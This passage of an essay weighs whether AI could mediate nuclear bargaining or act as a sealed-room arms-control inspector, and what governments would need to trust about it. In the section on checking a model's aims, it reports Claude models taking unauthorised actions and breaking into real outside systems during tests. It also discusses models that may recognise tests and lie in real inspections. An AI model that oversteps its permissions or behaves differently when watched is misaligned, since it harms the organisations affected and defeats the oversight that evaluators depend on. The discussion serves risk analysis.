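Fearon is less convinced by a third explanation, that some goods cannot be divided, because states can usually offer something else in exchange, take turns or draw lots. He also sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who start wars that other people suffer for. The theory doesn't cover false alarms either, because they can prompt a leader to launch missiles even when bargaining has not failed.

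### Which of these obstacles AI could change

AI might help most with hidden information. If states A and B agreed that A would win a war 60% of the time, a 60–40 division of what they were disputing would be better than war for both, however much or little fighting would hurt them. An AI could therefore identify a deal without knowing how determined either side was, provided both trusted its estimate of the odds. A might still hold out for 70%, but both would know that a deal better than war existed.

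Such an estimate would be hard to make, especially for a nuclear war, and disclosing it could change the odds. If a mediator had told Russia in 1904 that its position was weak, Russia could have sent reinforcements before Japan attacked. Japan, expecting this, would have had good reason to keep its plans from the mediator.

Better information helps much less when nobody can enforce promises. Two states could agree perfectly about the advantage of striking first and still be unable to trust each other. Unlike submarines that can survive an attack, a smarter mediator would not reduce that advantage. But AI could help with shifts in power. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid war by limiting the source of its new strength, and an AI inspector might check that it had done so.

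To solve the gunslingers' problem directly, an AI would need the power to punish whoever broke the deal. States could try a mild version of this by depositing money that a program would pay out if one of them cheated. That would not need general AI, and no realistic deposit would matter much to a government that feared a disarming strike.

### An inspector in a sealed room

Suppose A and B want to limit all their warheads, including those in storage, but neither will show the other its records. They could proceed like this:

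1. They choose an AI model together, and each side's experts test it.
2. They install it on computers in a sealed building that both sides guard.
3. Each side gives it secret records, such as warhead locations, factory logs and military orders.
4. The model compares these with one another and with satellite images, then answers "compliant" or "not compliant".
5. Both sides watch as the guards destroy the computers' memory.

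Zero-knowledge checks can already protect a warhead's design, but they are limited to narrow questions about physical measurements. A general AI could judge whether thousands of documents were consistent with each other or whether a gap in a factory's records was suspicious. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes using trusted models in this way, for private computations that are not yet feasible with cryptography. Unlike a human inspector, the AI could also be made to forget the secrets afterwards.

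Some of the technology needed for AI-mediated negotiation already exists. *Conditional Recall* (2025) studies such negotiation and disclosure inside secure hardware, which keeps data hidden even from the company that runs the computer. Users can check the model's hash before sharing secrets. On recent Nvidia chips, the protection slows the computer by no more than 7%.

Even one-word answers can reveal a lot if a state may ask many questions. If it divided a country into a million squares, it could find a launcher with 20 answers by asking each time whether the launcher was in a particular half of the remaining squares. The treaty would therefore have to fix the question in advance. Asking whether a state has more than 1,000 warheads gives away little, while asking whether there is a warhead at a particular base gives away a target.

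The same room could hold a mediator that announces a deal only if both sides would accept it. If A privately said it would accept as little as 50 and B said it would concede as much as 70, the mediator might propose 60. But each side could gain by exaggerating. If both did, with A claiming to need 68 and B claiming it would concede only 52, the mediator would find no deal. A general AI could check these claims against secret files, but governments would then have a reason to falsify the files.

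Some evidence suggests that AI can mediate when people are not hiding much. In a Google DeepMind experiment published in *Science* in 2024, small groups of British participants discussed public policy and preferred an AI's statement of their common ground to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The participants had no military secrets and little to gain from lying about their views, so the result is stronger evidence that AI can find acceptable wording than that it can overcome deception.

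### What each side would have to believe

Before relying on the inspector, each government would need confidence in several things:

| Each side must believe that | How it could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The builder hid nothing in the model | Joint tests, or a separate model from each side | Behaviour that appears only in rare situations |
| The approved model is the one that answers | A hash or a cryptographic proof | Whether the approved model is honest |
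| The secrets will not leak | Secure chips, guards and one-word answers | Hidden flaws in the chips or the building |
| The model has no harmful aims of its own | Tests and study of its inner workings | Whether it behaves the same when it matters |
| The other side's records are complete | Satellites and spot checks | Warheads that nobody recorded |

A state would need to be very confident that its secrets won't leak. If the agreement brings it 40 units of benefit and losing its secrets would do 2,000 units of harm, it should refuse unless it thinks the chance of a leak is below 2%. The 2% limit applies to the combined risk from a dishonest builder, a faulty chip, a bribed guard and the model itself.

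Proving which model answered is the most tractable part. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a cryptographic method that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a given answer came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. At that rate, an inspection that needed an hour of computing would take three or four days to prove on the same machines, which would be acceptable for an annual report but too slow for a crisis. The proof also does not show that the model's answer is true.

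Secure hardware is harder to achieve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre that both sides trust, but warns that they would probably find it difficult to trust existing chips. Simpler precautions, such as on-site staff with little outside contact, could work sooner but require more political will. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) raises the same difficulty about using a neutral intermediary to test companies' AI systems. This needs no new technology, but the owners would have to give up some control, which hostile governments would probably find harder than companies do.

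To avoid relying on a single builder, the governments could each bring a model and accept a verdict only if both models reached it. Russia would not then have to trust an American company's verdict. But if the verdicts differed, the governments would again argue about whose evidence was better, and neither could show its evidence without revealing the secrets that the room was meant to protect.

### Whether anyone can check a model's aims

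A model's aims are the weakest point in the scheme, because researchers cannot yet verify them. The best recent evidence comes from outside reviews of AI companies. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. The reviewers, from the independent evaluator METR, thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk as of July 2026. But their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". That reason would not apply to an AI capable enough to mediate between nuclear powers.

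Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that harmful behaviour that appears only in certain situations may be harder to find than it expects. This matters a great deal for an inspector. If a model answered honestly in 3,000 practice inspections, governments could be 95% confident that it would lie in fewer than one in 1,000 similar cases. But a model that could tell practice from reality might pass all 3,000 and then lie in a real inspection.

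Recent incidents give practical grounds for this concern. In a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had switched off the usual safeguards and asked the model to break into a simulated network, so the rate would probably be far lower in ordinary use.

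Builders can also be slow to learn what their models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The company's first search covered about 141,000 records but missed a batch that included an incident from January. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR. A much larger search then found no further cases as serious. A rival government with partial access would have little chance of finding everything, given that a company with full access overlooked an incident for seven months.

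*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that methods for reverse-engineering neural networks do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests.

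Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible so that outsiders can judge for themselves. Secrecy makes that difficult even between companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The problem would be worse between governments. To trust an AI inspector, a rival would want to know how its builder had trained it, and the builder would be reluctant to reveal that.

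In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. States have accepted human inspectors, whose aims nobody can verify either, but those were limited visits in which the hosts controlled what the inspectors saw. No state has given one person a rival's complete nuclear records as well as its own.

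### Dangers that add up over time

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a broader argument that does not depend on any particular device. He distinguishes "state risks", which accumulate while the world stays in a dangerous condition, from "step risks", which come with a single transition. Nuclear war is a state risk, because every year in which rival states have nuclear weapons adds to the total chance of war. Building superintelligence is a step risk. If that step went well and produced capable, well-governed AI, the AI could sharply reduce the nuclear risk in every later year.

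The strength of Bostrom's argument depends on how risky the transition to superintelligence is. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as calling 10% a reasonable figure for the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. Suppose the transition carries a 10% risk and would end nuclear risk if it succeeded. The cumulative risk of a nuclear catastrophe would reach 10% after about 44 years at the nuclear experts' rate of 0.24% a year, or after about 210 years at the superforecasters' rate of 0.05%. Someone who compares building superintelligence with never building it, and looks centuries ahead, could therefore find the argument persuasive.

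The comparison changes if the alternative is to delay general AI. A ten-year delay would add about 2.4 percentage points of nuclear risk on the experts' figures and 0.5 on the superforecasters'. If researchers used those years to cut the risk of the transition from 10% to 7%, waiting would be safer on either estimate. The AI catastrophe would also be worse, since Hinton was talking about human extinction and the survey's figures are for a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, in which case the nuclear benefit would never arrive.

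Bostrom's argument also assumes that power would be highly concentrated. To end the danger of nuclear war for good, an AI would have to stop any state from preparing one, or serve an authority that could. It would provide the enforcement that Fearon's gunslingers lack. States might create such an authority by consent, but if they trusted one another enough to do so, they could probably agree on deep cuts in nuclear weapons first. If one state tried to impose it, the others would have a strong reason to attack before it succeeded. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to this danger and considers commitment problems the more important cause. Even after a peaceful transition, nobody could stop whoever controlled the AI from abusing it.

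### Knowledge, will and the price of trust

Leaders have often declined measures they already understand, such as giving up launch on warning or keeping New START's limits after the treaty expired. *The puzzle of war* adds irrational leaders and "unreasonable" preferences to the causes of war in Fearon's theory, and better advice may do little about either. A leader who values conquest more than peace, or whose popularity depends on confrontation, can ignore an AI adviser. An AI persuasive enough to change such a leader's mind could also persuade other leaders to start wars, and would be hard to reconcile with human control.

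Part of the problem is still a lack of knowledge. In the Carnegie Endowment workshops, experts struggled to suggest practical ways to stop a war from escalating after the first nuclear explosion. A more capable AI might find some. Governments would need to trust its aims less than an inspector's, because people could examine a proposed treaty or a simple measuring device before using it. For example, an AI might design a warhead detector so simple that engineers from both countries could check every part. Designing such tools is probably a better use of a very capable AI than asking rivals to believe its one-word verdicts. Nobody knows whether these inventions would require general AI or only better versions of present systems.

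The best reply to the argument about political will is that less intrusive inspection changes what leaders will accept. Suppose a government values a treaty at 40 and the secrets that inspections would expose at 50. It refuses to sign, and critics blame a lack of political will. If a new inspection method cut the loss from exposure to 10, the same leaders with the same aims would gain 30 by signing. Something similar may have happened when better satellites made SALT I possible.

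This reply works best where fear of exposure prevents an agreement, as it plausibly does with limits on stored warheads. Fear of exposure does not explain why governments keep weapons on high alert or leave a hotline unanswered, since changing these policies would expose few secrets. Rivals would also need considerable trust before they could build the sealed room. They could start with material whose exposure would do little harm, such as old records, and give the inspector more only after years of good results. The Federation of American Scientists similarly recommends starting with lower-risk uses, including verification support, while preventing their gradual spread into more sensitive decisions.
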